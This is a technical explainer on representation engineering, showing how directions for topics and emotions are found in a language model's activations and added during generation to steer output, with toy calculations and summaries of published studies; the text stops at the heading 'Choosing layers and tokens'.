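# Representation engineering: finding and amplifying a language model's internal directions for topics and emotions

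## What representation engineering is and what it acts on

Representation engineering (RepE) is a family of methods for finding the pattern of activity inside a neural network that goes with a concept, such as anger, honesty or weddings, and for strengthening or weakening that pattern while the network runs. Researchers mostly apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The name comes from *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, who call finding the pattern "representation reading" and changing it "representation control". Reading lets a researcher measure how strongly anger figures in what a model is processing, without relying on its output text. The researcher can then use control to strengthen the anger pattern and see whether the text gets angrier.

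Representation engineering usually amplifies an emotion such as anger by shifting nearly all the numbers at some layer of the model at once, each by its own amount. Popular accounts often call this "boosting the anger neurons", which is inaccurate because the combination of shifts relates to anger, rather than any single number. Understanding why requires a rough idea of what a language model computes between one word and the next.

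### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. A transformer first uses a lookup table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Many early steering experiments used GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its embeddings has 1,600 numbers.

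The list then travels up the stack. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention block brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, which is how the list for "because", in the prompt "I hate you because", comes to reflect the word "hate". The feed-forward block works on each token's list separately. Each block adds to a token's running list, usually called the residual stream, without overwriting it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) therefore describes the residual stream as a communication channel shared by all the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). It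 then samples a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so the four-word prompt produces 192 activations of 1,600 numbers each. Training determines what these numbers do, but nobody labels them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent.

### Neurons and directions

A neuron, in the loose sense, is one coordinate of an activation: number 731 out of 1,600, say. (Some authors keep the word for the intermediate units inside a feed-forward block, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) does. Both kinds turn out to have the same problem.)

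A list of 1,600 numbers can also be treated as an arrow with a direction in 1,600-dimensional space. If activations had only two coordinates, the direction for anger might be v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. The dot product measures how far an activation points along v, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. For the activation (4, 3) it is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and for (−4, 3) it is 0. The second neuron has the value 3 in both cases, so you couldn't tell from that neuron alone that the first activation points almost straight along the anger direction and the second doesn't point along it at all.

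The dot product grows with the length of the activation, so (8, 6) scores 9.6, twice the score of (4, 3). Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both arrows gives the cosine, which depends only on their directions. The cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Both (4, 3) and (8, 6) have a cosine of 0.96 with v.

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. If v = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for anger, adding 2v to the activations (4, 3) gives (5.2, 4.6), which raises the dot product with v from 4.8 to 6.8. Both neurons' activations change, and neither neuron represents anger on its own.

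Few individual neurons represent a single concept such as anger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, describes what such a neuron would look like for the colour blue. Its value would be large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that value would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. Bills and colleagues looked for explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), they found explanations that tracked the neuron's actual behaviour well (a correlation of at least 0.8) for more than a thousand neurons, but the explanations failed for the vast majority. One difficulty, visible in image models, is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number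 in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two in the image classifier ResNet50. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

Part of the reason is that a network cannot give each concept its own neuron if it represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument. The network can still give each concept its own direction if the directions overlap a little, which works because only a few concepts are active at any one time. As a result, an intervention meant for one concept can shift others that share the same neurons, and several interventions at once can amplify or cancel each other (Bartoszcze,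 Munshi and colleagues, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, 2025).

The axes of the residual stream are also, in theory, arbitrary. If you rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match, the output stays the same while every neuron takes on new values. A single coordinate should therefore be no more likely to carry a meaning than a direction picked at random. In practice, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that the axes do matter somewhat, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. So it would be too strong to call neurons meaningless, but a researcher looking for anger has little reason to expect it on one axis.

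### Where the idea came from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on word meanings before the transformer existed. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks on plain text to obtain one vector per word, then answered analogy questions by adding and subtracting the vectors. In the famous example, "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives a vector closest to "Queen". The result is slightly weaker than its fame suggests. The search for the nearest word excludes the words in the question, and in one comparison on nearly 20,000 analogies, their skip-gram network got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones right. However, only the exact word counted as correct, and with a vocabulary of 82,000, guessing would have scored about zero. The difference between two vectors did carry a relation, such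 as male to female or big to biggest, that transferred to other words.

The best case for talking about neurons comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. One of its 4,096 units, or neurons, tracked whether the review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%. Holding the unit at +1 during generation produced positive reviews, and holding it at −1 produced negative ones, though not perfectly, since one of the negative samples opens with "Great little item".

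So boosting a single neuron can work. But this network was trained only on product reviews, whose content depends heavily on whether the buyer liked the product. A neuron is also itself a direction, one that runs along a single axis, and the sentiment neuron is a special case in which the concept happened to line up with an axis.

Research on image classifiers produced a way to find directions without relying on luck. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through a classifier, then took the direction at one layer that separated the two sets of activations. They could then compute whether a small shift along the "striped" direction raised the score for "zebra". They could also rank pictures by their cosine similarity to a concept's direction. When they ranked images of stripes by similarity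 to "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield some direction, which remains a problem for the field. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose effect was not consistent across the runs.

Researchers had already learned to edit generated faces by adding a "smile" direction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did something similar with text. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unmodified model continued with an insult, while the modified one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Earlier groups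 had run a separate numerical search to find each vector of this kind, whereas this method needed only two short prompts and a subtraction.

Turner and colleagues also argue that changing a model's activations could bring out abilities that prompting can't. For example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be able to write eloquent mathematics, but no prompt will get it to, because it has correctly learned that such text is very rare. Adding the patterns for both eloquence and mathematics to its activations might work. This is a conjecture, and their experiments on topic, sentiment and toxicity do not settle it.

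### Top-down and bottom-up

A few months later, Zou and colleagues grouped this work under the name "representation engineering" and broadened it. They extracted directions for truthfulness, morality, probability, emotion and power-seeking. They wanted reading and control to inform each other, whereas activation engineering had mainly been about control. They also added ways to train a model's weights towards a chosen pattern instead of adding a vector each time the model runs.

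They also gave the field a top-down philosophy, which they contrasted with mechanistic interpretability. In representation engineering, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for the activity across a whole layer that goes with it, without tracing the connections underneath. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers a network into circuits of connected neurons or features, so it works from the bottom up, understanding the small parts first and then assembling them.

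The contrast comes from cognitive neuroscience, where the two outlooks are named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield. In some experiments, for example, monkeys judge which way a cloud of moving dots is drifting. A Sherringtonian explanation follows the signal from cell to cell, from neurons that respond to motion to neurons that accumulate the evidence and prompt an eye movement. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice, and describes the point's path. Zou and colleagues want Hopfieldian explanations of language models.

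They object to the first style partly because finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. They also think circuits are unlikely to fully explain a neural network even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers. That conclusion seems hasty, since a network with backup circuits would also keep working. The practical objection is more persuasive, but top-down search has limits too. It finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and researchers can find a direction that works well without learning much about how the network computes it.

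### Four tests for a direction

Any two sets of inputs yield a direction, so the researcher needs a way to tell whether it means anything. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment for testing a candidate direction, such as one for anger.

In a correlation test, the researcher checks whether the dot product with the direction predicts anger in texts that weren't used to find the direction, preferably including texts of a different kind. Success shows that information about anger can be read from that layer. But the model might not use that information, and the direction might track something that often occurs with anger, such as swearing, rather than anger itself.

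A manipulation test adds or subtracts the direction and compares the output with the unmodified model's. If adding it makes the text angrier and subtracting it makes the text calmer, the direction can cause angry text, which correlation alone cannot show. The model may not ordinarily produce angry text this way, though, because a large enough change might work through a mechanism that plays little part in normal operation.

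Termination tests whether a direction is necessary for a task. The researcher removes the component of every activation that lies along the direction and measures what the model can no longer do, much as neuroscientists study patients with lesions. If the model gets worse at recognising anger, that is evidence that the direction was necessary, although directions overlap and the drop may come from damage to something else. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

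In a recovery test, the researcher removes the concept completely, confirms that the model has lost the ability that depends on it, and then puts back only the identified pattern. If the ability returns, the pattern was sufficient for it. Geneticists do the same in rescue experiments, where they restore a gene to an organism that lacks it. The recovery test is the most demanding of the four because the concept must be completely removed before the pattern can be tested.

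A direction that does well on one of these tests can fail another, as Zou and colleagues found for utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it. They took pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other, and used several methods to extract directions from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the best at identifying the better scenario, but adding or subtracting it had almost no effect on the model's output. A direction computed from contrasting prompts did well at both prediction and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference of means (average activation for the good scenarios minus average for the bad) performed best overall. The steering scores deserve some caution because a sentiment classifier judged the output, and cheerful wording can describe a bad outcome.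 Zou and colleagues ran no recovery test on utility, and most of the other experiments in their paper test correlation or manipulation.

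## How the direction for a topic or emotion is found

Nearly every method of finding a concept's direction contrasts inputs that contain the concept with inputs that don't. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at some layer, and reduces the difference to a single direction. Methods differ mostly in how they choose the inputs and how they compute the direction from the activations. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) names four steering methods that need such contrasts and describes this requirement as an inherent limitation of existing work.

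### Subtracting averages

The difference of means is the simplest option:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Suppose a model has only three neurons. Two angry sentences produce the activations (3, 0, 4) and (3, 2, 2), and two calm ones produce (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The angry average is (3, 1, 3) and the calm average is (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the calm average from the angry one gives (2, −1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Dividing by 3 gives the unit direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

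All three neurons have nonzero components in this direction. The second neuron's component is negative because its activation tends to be lower in the angry sentences (0 and 2) than in the calm ones (1 and 3).

The dot products with the unit direction are 4.67 and 2.67 for the angry sentences and 1 and 0.33 for the calm ones. Any threshold between 1 and 2.67 therefore separates the two groups, though the direction was computed from these same four sentences.

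Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as being in English, but not differences unrelated to the concept. If all the angry sentences were about traffic and all the calm ones about gardening, v would partly be a direction for traffic, and researchers couldn't tell this from the subtraction alone. This is why they like contrast pairs, which are alike in everything except the concept.

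### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues call their standard extraction method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), after the scanning methods used in neuroscience. It begins with a set of stimuli, short texts that vary in how they relate to the concept. The stimuli for emotions were over 1,200 brief scenarios, such as "Someone parks their car blocking your driveway" for anger and "Finding a worm in your apple" for disgust.

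They then put each stimulus into a template. The general version opens with "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following", gives the stimulus, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of [concept] is". To predict the next word, the model has to estimate how much of the concept the stimulus contains. Zou and colleagues found that vivid stimuli alone did not guarantee a clear signal, but with the template, even stimuli that were unlabelled or written by the model itself could work.

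The next step is to record the activation at the last token of the template, just before the model would fill in the amount. For a concept c, this gives the set

A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(s_i))[−1] : s_i in S }

Here S is the set of stimuli, T_c(s_i) is stimulus s_i inside the template, Rep(M, x) is the set of activations that model M computes for input x, and [−1] selects those at the last token. The researcher repeats this for each layer of interest.

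To get from these activations to one direction, Zou and colleagues mainly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They divide the stimuli into pairs, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and normalise the differences. If D_i is the difference for pair i and D̄ is the average difference, the first principal component is

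v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v · (D_i − D̄))²

They call v the reading vector. The score of a new text x is its dot product with v, Rep(M, x) · v.

The pairs can be random. One scenario in a random pair will usually be angrier than the other, so anger contributes, positively or negatively, to many of the differences. If nothing else varies as much, the first principal component is the direction for anger. Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because it finds this direction without labeled scenarios. They still need a few labels afterwards to determine whether v or −v points toward more anger, since PCA can't distinguish them, and to help choose the layer.

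Zou and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that 5 to 128 stimuli are typically enough, though in the appendix they count pairs instead. Either
 number is very small for vectors with thousands of coordinates. They report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average. They attribute this to samples that happened to share some superficial feature, which the first component then picked up.

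Honesty and power-seeking need a different template, because they are things a model does rather than properties of a text. Zou and colleagues call these functions. In the template for honesty, an instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the same statement follows in both versions. They record activations at every token of the response, since the model has to carry out the function each time it produces one:

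A_f⁺ = { Rep(M, T_f⁺(q_i, a_i^k))[−1] : (q_i, a_i) in S, 0 < k ≤ length of a_i }

A_f⁻ is defined the same way, but with the opposite template T_f⁻. q_i is an instruction, a_i is the response to it, and a_i^k is the first k tokens of that response. Each value of k gives one contrast pair, so a 20-token response gives 20.

For functions, the inputs to PCA are (−1)^i (A_f⁺ − A_f⁻), so every other difference has its sign reversed. The toy example shows why this helps. Pairing each angry sentence with a calm one gives the differences (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, 1). PCA ordinarily starts by subtracting the average. Without the sign reversals, that average is (2, −1, 2), which is the direction we want. Subtracting it would leave (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so the first component would be the third neuron alone.

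Reversing the second difference gives (−2, 1, −1). The average of the two differences becomes (0, 0, 1), and subtracting it leaves (2, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, −2). The first component is now (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), the same direction as the difference of means. This example skips normalising the differences, which would change the numbers slightly. Random pairs don't need the reversal because their order is already mixed. On real data, PCA and the difference of means give similar directions only when the concept is the main thing that varies within the pairs.

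All these directions stay fixed once the researcher has computed them. Zou and colleagues also use a "contrast vector", which they compute separately for each input. They run the input under two opposite prompts, such as an honest one and a dishonest one, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The resulting vector is tailored to that input but requires extra computation every time.

### Anthropic's recipe for emotion vectors

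The most elaborate use of the difference of means on emotions comes from the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted a vector for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "droopy" and "vindictive", in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They went about it as follows:

1. They had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The topics include an eviction notice and a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
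2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for the emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components of those activations, and took as many as were needed to explain 50% of the variance. They removed these components from each emotion vector.

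In symbols, if m_e is the average activation for emotion e from step 2 and m̄ is the average of m_e over the 171 emotions, then

v_e = m_e − m̄

final v_e = v_e − Σ_k (v_e · p_k) p_k

where the p_k are the unit-length components from the neutral dialogues. Since every emotion gets the same 100 topics, the subtraction should cancel most of what is due to the topic.

The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the last step, called projecting out, is meant to reduce those responses. In the toy example, if neutral text varied mainly along the third neuron, p would be (0, 0, 1), and projecting it out would turn (2, −1, 2) into (2, −1, 0). If the third neuron also carried anger, that information would be lost. In Claude, the step removed some of the jitter from token to token, but the main findings held without this step. Sofroniew and colleagues still think the vectors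 probably contain some confounds from the stories.

They repeated the extraction at each layer but mostly used vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model. They argue that activations around that depth represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write, not just the emotional tone of the latest word.

What is subtracted also affects the result. Anthropic's anger vector measures how anger differs from the average emotion. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted neutral text instead and found that even opposite emotions had positive cosines. The cosine between happy and sad was 0.32 in SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues report negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness. Jeong presents this as a difference between small and large models,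 but I suspect the choice of what to subtract accounts for some of it.

For example, suppose that happiness is at (5, 2) relative to neutral text and sadness is at (5, −2), where the first coordinate measures something that all emotional stories share. The cosine between them is 21/29, or about 0.72. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), moves them to (0, 2) and (0, −2) and changes the cosine to −1, even though the model is the same.

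Tagliabue and colleagues had a similar problem with a direction for pain, as Barenholtz (2026) recounts in *World Properties without World Models*. They originally subtracted a pool of control sentences, some of which were about fear and other negative emotions. The resulting direction looked specific to pain because its cosine with fear was only 0.12. When they built the pain and fear directions against a common neutral baseline, that cosine was 0.58, and the cosine with negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

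### One contrast pair or hundreds

Activation addition, the "Love" minus "Hate" method, needs only one pair of contrasting prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtract the activations at each position. The result is a short sequence of vectors, one per token. For the topic of weddings, they contrasted "I talk about weddings constantly" with "I do not talk about weddings constantly". In other experiments they compared the word "weddings" with a blank, since the two prompts needn't be opposites.

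Using a single pair of prompts is quick, but the vector also includes every other difference between them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes this single-pair version as sensitive to prompt noise. To reduce this noise, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the differences across hundreds of varied contrast pairs.

In the toy example, the two pair differences, (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, 1), are each off by 1 on the third neuron, in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels the errors. If the errors are independent from pair to pair, averaging n pairs reduces the error by a factor of about √n, so 400 pairs would leave about a twentieth of the error in a single pair.

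But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the pairs share, such as the quirks of a common template, no matter how many pairs are used. Most steering work uses handwritten contrasts, often questions with a positive and a negative answer. *AutoLexSteer* cites an earlier warning from Tigges and colleagues that such set-ups can capture shortcuts instead of the mechanism of interest.

### Directions from training

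Instead of subtracting averages, the researcher can train a classifier to predict from an activation whether the concept is present. Logistic regression, the usual choice, learns a vector w and a number b such that

P(anger | a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

for an activation a. The vector w is then the concept direction.

A classifier is trained only to separate the groups, so its direction can differ from the difference of means. In the toy example, the direction with the widest gap between the angry and calm sentences is (2, 0, 1). Logistic regression converges to the same direction, given enough training and no penalty on large weights. This direction gives the second neuron zero weight, even though that neuron is lower on average in the angry sentences, because the other neurons are enough to separate the groups. This may be part of the reason why the logistic regression direction for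 utility was so good at prediction and so poor at steering in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

A recursive feature machine, a method that a 2026 paper in *Science* applied to language models, can also learn from relationships that aren't linear. It first fits a smooth function f that predicts the concept from an activation by comparing it with the training activations, where similar ones count for more. It then computes the gradient of f at each training activation, i.e. the direction in which a small shift would raise the prediction fastest. With g_i for the gradient at activation i, the average over n activations gives the matrix

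M = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

which is large along directions that matter for the prediction. The method fits f again, now measuring the squared distance between activations a and a′ as (a − a′)ᵀ M (a − a′), so that differences along the important directions count for more. After a few rounds, the concept direction is the top eigenvector of M, the unit vector v that makes the average of (g_i · v)² largest. This resembles PCA on gradients instead of activations, and here too the researcher needs labels to fix the sign.

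One can also skip reading altogether and search for a vector that changes the output in the right way. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that vectors from activation differences may not match the behaviour they are supposed to produce. Its method, BiPO, starts from pairs of responses, one showing the target behaviour and one its opposite. It keeps the model's weights frozen and uses gradient descent to adjust v so as to increase

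log P(target response | v added) − log P(opposite response | v added)

relative to the unmodified model, with the opposite goal when v is subtracted. Earlier work by Subramani and colleagues had used gradient descent to find vectors that made a model produce particular sentences almost perfectly.

A vector from this kind of search should be good at changing the output, because the search selects for that. But it may not resemble any pattern the model produces when it reads or writes angry text, so it's weaker evidence about how the model represents anger.

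### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far require the researcher to name a concept first, but a sparse autoencoder finds features before anyone has named them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to break the main model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of ordinary text, then look at which passages activate each feature to work out what it represents.

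For an activation a, the autoencoder computes how active each feature is, then uses these values to rebuild the activation:

f_i = max(0, e_i · a + b_i)

â = b + Σ f_i d_i

The vector e_i detects feature i, and d_i is the direction that feature i adds back. There are usually many more features than neurons: a model with 1,600 neurons per activation might get 16,000 features. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

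The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. (The d_i have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could get around the penalty by shrinking the f_i and growing the d_i.)

If feature i is active on angry texts, d_i is a candidate direction for anger. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Templeton and colleagues found thousands of interpretable features with emotional, social and moral content this way in 2024. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that Wu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to extract emotion features.

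The drawback is that researchers have to train an extra network and guess the meaning of each feature from examples, and what they think of as one emotion may be split between several features. Jeong mistakenly describes Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors as coming from a sparse autoencoder, but they come from the averages described above.

### How layer, token position and stimuli change the result

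The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. Zou and colleagues used LAT to pick answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one small set of stimuli for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy was 54.2% when they chose the layer on validation examples and 64.2% at the best layer. The second figure is optimistic because it relies on hindsight, but the ten-point gap suggests how much the layer can affect accuracy.

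Jeong computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors for 20 emotions at four depths in the 24-layer model SmolLM2. A lower average means the emotions are easier to tell apart. The average was 0.96 a quarter of the way up, 0.36 halfway, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the top. Jeong attributes the two high averages to information about the current token dominating the early layers and information about the next token dominating the last ones.

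The best layer is sometimes earlier than the middle. When Turner and colleagues tried their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, it worked best at layer 6 of 48, where over 90% of outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. A topic that shows up in individual words may be available at earlier layers than an emotion that depends on context.

The token position also affects what the direction picks up. Zou and colleagues tested their utility direction on prompts with a misleading hint, in which the user says they think the happiness of a scenario is low (or high). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the hint lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token "happiness". Presumably the hint affects the last token more because the model is about to give its answer there.

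In a dialogue, the direction also depends on whose words the researcher averages over. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors from conversations in which the two speakers felt different emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion resembled those from the stories, but the vectors for the other speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to these, even though the emotion words were the same.

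Jeong also compared texts that a model writes with texts that it only reads, and found that emotions were better separated in the written ones in all seven comparable cases. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the two conditions differed in other ways that could explain the result. The written condition used ten stories per emotion and the activation at the midpoint, while the reading condition used three passages and the activation at the last token.

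Confounds in the stimuli are the hardest problem to rule out. Anthropic's prompt forbids naming the emotion, but the stories still contain words associated with it. In one story for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Barenholtz took stories that another researcher had generated with the same prompt for 12 emotions, and replaced the language model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. Difference-of-means directions computed from these averages matched 41–51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. So a direction could do fairly well on such stories by tracking which words tend to occur together.

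High accuracy on new examples from the same source doesn't show that a classifier has learned to recognise emotion. Anthropic's researchers trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise 15 emotions in generated dialogues, including ones where the speaker hides the emotion or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, it was right 71–83% of the time in four of the five settings and 39% in the other, compared with under 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

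## How the direction is amplified while the model writes

Once a researcher has a direction for anger, amplifying it takes one extra addition inside the model each time the model computes the next token:

1. Choose the layers at which to intervene and the token positions whose activations to change.
2. Set the steering strength, which determines how large a multiple of the direction to add.
3. Run the model on the text so far. At each chosen layer and position, replace the activation h with h' = h + αv, then let the remaining layers carry on from h'.
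4. Sample the next token from the probabilities that come out.
5. Append the token to the text and return to step 3.

Here v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the distance to move along it. A negative α weakens the concept. Researchers call v a steering vector when they use it this way. Adding it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves normally again as soon as the researcher stops.

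### From the addition to the next word

The toy model with three neurons shows how the addition changes the text. Its direction for anger was v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Suppose the model has written "I'm" and must choose between "furious" and "fine", and that its final activation is h = (1, 2, 0). It scores each word by taking the dot product of h with that word's output weights, which are (1, 0, 1) for "furious" and (0, 1.5, 0) for "fine". So "furious" scores 1 and "fine" scores 3. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

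P("furious") = e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12

The length of h is √5, or about 2.24. Adding a vector half as long means setting α to 1.12, which gives h' = (1.75, 1.63, 0.75). The scores are now 2.49 and 2.44, so "furious" has a 51% chance. If strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of h, the results are:

| Strength | Steered activation | Score of "furious" | Score of "fine" | Chance of "furious" |
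|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 0.5 | (1.75, 1.63, 0.75) | 2.49 | 2.44 | 51% |
| 1 | (2.49, 1.25, 1.49) | 3.98 | 1.88 | 89% |
| 2 | (3.98, 0.51, 2.98) | 6.96 | 0.76 | 99.8% |

The addition lowers the second neuron's value, which reduces the score of "fine". Raising only the first neuron's value by 1.12, which is closer to what people imagine by "boosting a neuron", would bring the chance of "furious" to just 29%.

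Turner and colleagues tried something similar in GPT-2-XL by adding only the first n of the wedding vector's 1,600 coordinates. Over six prompts, the number of wedding words mostly rose smoothly with n, as you'd expect if the concept is spread over many neurons. But on one prompt, the first 1,120 coordinates produced more wedding words than all 1,600. They take this as evidence that the concept lines up partly with individual neurons.

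In the toy model, the steered activation goes straight to the output, so the effect is easy to calculate. Researchers usually add the vector in the middle of the stack, and many later blocks then process the result, so they have to test what a given α does.

### Measuring the strength

The same α can be a nudge at one layer and overwhelming at another, because activations differ in length. In GPT-2-XL, for example, activations are much shorter in the earliest layers than later on. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state strength relative to the average length of the activations at the layer, measured over a large dataset:

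α = strength × average activation length at that layer

To test whether emotion vectors change Claude's preferences, they used a strength of 0.5, which means the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. In the toy example, strength is instead a fraction of the length of h itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also scale their vectors to the average activation length at the layer in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

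Turner and colleagues' coefficients are on a different scale because they multiply the raw difference between two activations, whatever its length. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked well at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. After this scaling, the vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations they added it to, which would be a strength of almost 10 on Anthropic's scale. They estimate that about 90% of the next layer's input at those positions then comes from the steering vector and 10% from the prompt.

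Surprisingly, GPT-2-XL can still write readable text after this. One reason may be that the vector is added only at the first few tokens of the prompt, so it doesn't directly change the activations at later tokens. The vector's direction also matters. Turner and colleagues tried random vectors matched in length to the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. When they matched its length at a coefficient of 1, the text changed little. At a coefficient of 10, the text changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent.

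A strength that suits one concept may not suit another. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried 14 coefficients between 0.5 and 300 at eight layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. At layer 10, the best coefficient was 0.5 for increasing agreeableness, 10 for increasing myopia (a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later), and −1 for decreasing myopia. Differences in the lengths of the vectors may explain some of the gap between concepts, but not the gap between adding and subtracting the same vector. Turner and colleagues, however, found that settings carried over fairly well within one model, as long as the concepts were about equally abstract.

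### What too much strength does

An activation holds the information the model has computed about a token's context, including the sentence's grammar and topic. Transformer blocks usually rescale an activation to a standard length before processing it, so adding a larger steering vector shrinks the part of the rescaled activation that carries this information.

This is easy to calculate in the toy example because h is at right angles to v (their dot product is 2/3 − 2/3 + 0 = 0). At strength s, the steered activation is √(1 + s²) times as long as h. After rescaling to the original length, h contributes 1/√(1 + s²) of what it did before, which is 89% at strength 0.5, 71% at strength 1 and 10% at strength 10. With so little of the context left, a real model may produce angry words even where only "of" or "the" would be grammatical.

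In Turner and colleagues' example of this kind of breakdown, GPT-2-XL wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it" before "This is my wedding" when one of their wedding vectors had a coefficient of 100. They say that steering can usually make the text far more wedding-related before the model loses its general competence. If words from the steering prompt appear too often, they suggest raising the frequency penalty, which makes tokens less likely the more often they have already appeared.

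The damage looks different when the model only has to choose an answer. In van der Weij and colleagues' experiments on two-option questions, oversteered models either gave an answer that wasn't one of the options or gave the same answer to nearly every question. The second failure is easy to mistake for a meaningful result. If "Yes" is the myopic answer to half the questions, a model that always says "Yes" scores 50% for myopia, whatever its preferences. The researchers therefore discarded any setting where over 5% of the answers were invalid or over 95% were identical. The unsteered model never gave an invalid answer.

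Too much strength can also produce fluent text with the wrong content. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma models far away from their usual assistant persona, the models began writing mystical, poetic prose regardless of the role the prompt had assigned. Researchers try a range of strengths and read the output because more strength doesn't always produce more of the same concept.

### Choosing layers and tokens

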